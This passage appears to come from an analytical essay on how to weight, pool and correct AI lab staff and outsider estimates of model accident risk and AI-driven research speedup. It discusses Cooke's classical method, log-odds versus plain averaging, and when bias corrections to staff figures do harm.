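A staff warning that a model is unsafe carries more weight than a reassurance, because it goes against the staff's interest and because people who lean towards approval will rarely reject a safe model. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that damaged the speaker's own interests, on the grounds that a person would have made them only if they were true.

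A stronger bias makes this difference larger. If staff approved 99% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, an approval would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.2%, while a rejection would raise it to 53%. A reader could then largely ignore approvals but not rejections.

Reassurances from several colleagues add less than they seem to. If 16 employees all said "safe" and their judgements were independent, the risk would fall to about 1 in 14,000. Counting them as 1.9 independent opinions instead gives a risk of about 4.5%. This estimate is rough because the formula for the effective number of opinions applies to averages, but it is much closer to the truth than assuming that all 16 judgements are independent.

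The calculation will be wrong if the reader misjudges how often staff would approve an unsafe model. If they would do so only 20% of the time, a reassurance would lower the risk to 2.3%. The calculation will also be wrong if the reader misjudges where the staff's interest lies. Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In doing so it admitted a danger, but it also advertised a powerful product and may have protected itself from lawsuits, so the warning deserves less weight than one that could only hurt the company.

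### How much weight each group should get

If an analyst averages everyone's answers, the largest group has the most influence on the result. Suppose 16 staff estimate, on average, a 4% chance that a model will cause a serious accident, and four outsiders estimate 14% on average. The average of all 20 answers is 6%. Giving the two groups equal weight raises it to 9%. Weighting each group by its effective number of opinions, 1.9 for staff and 3.1 for outsiders, raises it to 10.2%.

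Staff may deserve more than 38% of the weight because they know more. If an individual employee's errors have half the variance of an outsider's, the staff's weight rises to 55% and the combined estimate falls to 8.5%. Some staff also know more than others. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what a speedup means than from an unbiased sample of everyone. But these employees may also be the most committed to the company, so publishing their answers alongside those of an unbiased sample would be sensible.

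Cooke's method replaces such guesses about knowledge with a test. Experts answer questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't, giving a range for each. An expert's weight is the product of two scores. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the calibration score measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should, while the information score rewards narrow ranges. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

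For example, two employees forecast how long ten projects will take. Each gives a middle value and a range that should contain the result 90% of the time. The first employee has one result below the range, one above it, and four in each half of the range, on either side of the middle value. The second has four results above the range and three in each half. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly, which is 0.83 for the first employee and 0.008 for the second. Even if the second employee's information score is 1.5 times as high because of narrower ranges, the first gets over 98% of the weight.

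Ten test questions give only weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is. Someone whose 90% ranges miss 20% of the time, twice as often as they should, still has a 68% chance of missing no more than two out of ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites critics who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The test questions can also be correlated with each other, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

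The evidence still favours testing experts when there are good questions to test them on. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. In 45 earlier studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions used to set the weights, so they provide little evidence of performance on new questions.

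Equal weights do well when all the experts are competent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used AI models as the experts and found simple averaging competitive when all of them were strong, but fragile once unreliable ones were included. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's method "fairly demanding", so it is hard to justify for a routine survey.

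At an AI lab, the test questions need to include some in which the employer has a stake. An employee may be well calibrated about oil prices and rival companies' launches but still overrate their own team's safety work. If the test used only neutral questions, that employee's estimates would get a high weight even on questions where loyalty biases them.

### Which kind of average to use

Once an analyst has chosen the weights, there are several ways to combine probabilities. Averaging log-odds means converting each probability to log-odds, averaging those, and converting back. Multiplying odds treats each group as having separate evidence. If both groups started from the same probability π, the combined odds are

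odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π

These methods can give very different answers. The last column assumes that both groups started from a 10% chance of an accident.

| Staff | Outsiders | Plain average | Log-odds average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

In the first row, 62% is correct if staff raised their estimate because of internal tests and outsiders raised theirs because of unrelated public incidents. The two groups then have separate evidence of risk, so the combined estimate should be higher than either group's. If both groups raised their estimates because of the same test results, the answer should stay at 30%, because multiplying would count those results twice.

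*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) used simulations to measure how much choosing the wrong method lowers the score. When two sources had independent evidence, averaging them scored about 21% lower than the correct method. When each source described a different possible situation and only one of them applied, averaging was correct, and multiplying the odds did worse than answering 50% every time. Averaging is therefore safer when you don't know how much evidence the groups share.

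Evidence from real forecasts is mixed on whether to average probabilities or log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log-odds typically does better on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' very low probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combined repeated forecasts by an AI system, found that log-odds averaging didn't consistently beat plain averaging.

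Log-odds averaging is a problem when forecasters have an interest in giving very low probabilities. In the last two rows of the table, the staff cut their estimate from 1% to 0.1% while the outsiders didn't change theirs. The plain average barely moves, but the log-odds average falls by two-thirds. If a company required extra safeguards for any risk above 2%, its staff could avoid them under log-odds averaging just by giving a lower estimate. For safety questions, averaging plain probabilities seems better unless the staff have a good record of forecasting rare events.

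Forecasters sometimes also move a combined probability further from 50%, because each person has seen only part of the evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The adjustment is better suited to forecasts from strangers with separate sources than to forecasts from colleagues who have all read the same internal report.

### When a correction does harm

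Corrections can make good estimates worse. By November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.5 gives 8. When staff earlier reported being 4 times as productive, Greenblatt guessed 1.55. The same proportional cut would reduce 12 to 4.7.

Cotra thinks the staff may have been about right. Like Greenblatt, Cotra reasons that computing power drives part of AI progress, so researchers would have to work perhaps four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra guesses that they would have to work about 10 times as fast to keep up that doubled pace, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

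That guess is very uncertain. If Anthropic's research compute grew as Tadepalli assumes, a speedup of about 2.2 would be enough, and even the largest of these corrections would be too small. Nobody yet knows which corrections would have made the staff's figure more accurate.

Staff may also have corrected their own estimates already. In the private figures that Brinsa describes, Anthropic had allowed for its estimate being too high. Dividing the 1.97 that METR calculated from those figures by 1.5, to correct for optimism again, would have given 1.3, well below METR's central estimate of about 2. METR's estimate is an imperfect check, because METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but it gives no support for cutting the company's figure by a third.

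METR's own employees, who gave the lowest answers in its survey, may have already adjusted those answers for overconfidence, so a further correction could count the same bias twice. HM Treasury avoids this problem by reducing its uplift when officials deal with a risk directly. Someone using a staff survey can avoid it by asking respondents whether they have already allowed for overconfidence, and by how much.

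The main drawback of discounting staff estimates is probably that it throws away information. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They now think METR's report implies a speedup of about that size. Mowshowitz argues that nobody should have been so surprised, since people at the labs had been saying publicly that progress was fast, and a system card six weeks earlier had included an estimated speedup of at least 1.5.

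A reader who automatically cut every insider's claim would have been further from METR's estimate than one who took the system card at face value. This doesn't prove that the insiders were unbiased, since they may predict fast progress whatever happens, and Lifland and colleagues themselves warn that staff may overstate their speedup.

There is a simple test for whether a full correction is likely to help. Subtracting the average past error removes the bias but adds the random error in that average. On the log scale, it improves matters only if the true bias is larger than

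standard deviation of errors / √(number of errors)

With five errors and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.22, or a factor of 1.25. If staff really overestimate by less than 25%, subtracting the full average would on balance make their estimates worse. Shrinkage reduces this risk but can't remove it if the prior is wrong.

A reasonable rule is to move a staff estimate only if similar people, using similar tools, have made several scored estimates of the same kind of thing and haven't already allowed for their errors. With the numbers used here, the lab's own record counts for more than the prior after about six past errors. Until then, it is better to widen the range around the staff's number than to move the number itself.

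Comparisons over time need less correction. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If respondents overstated both figures by the same factor, the multiplier still grew by about half, because the factor cancels. This doesn't hold if the bias also grew, as it might at a lab where the value of staff shares rose sharply between the two dates.
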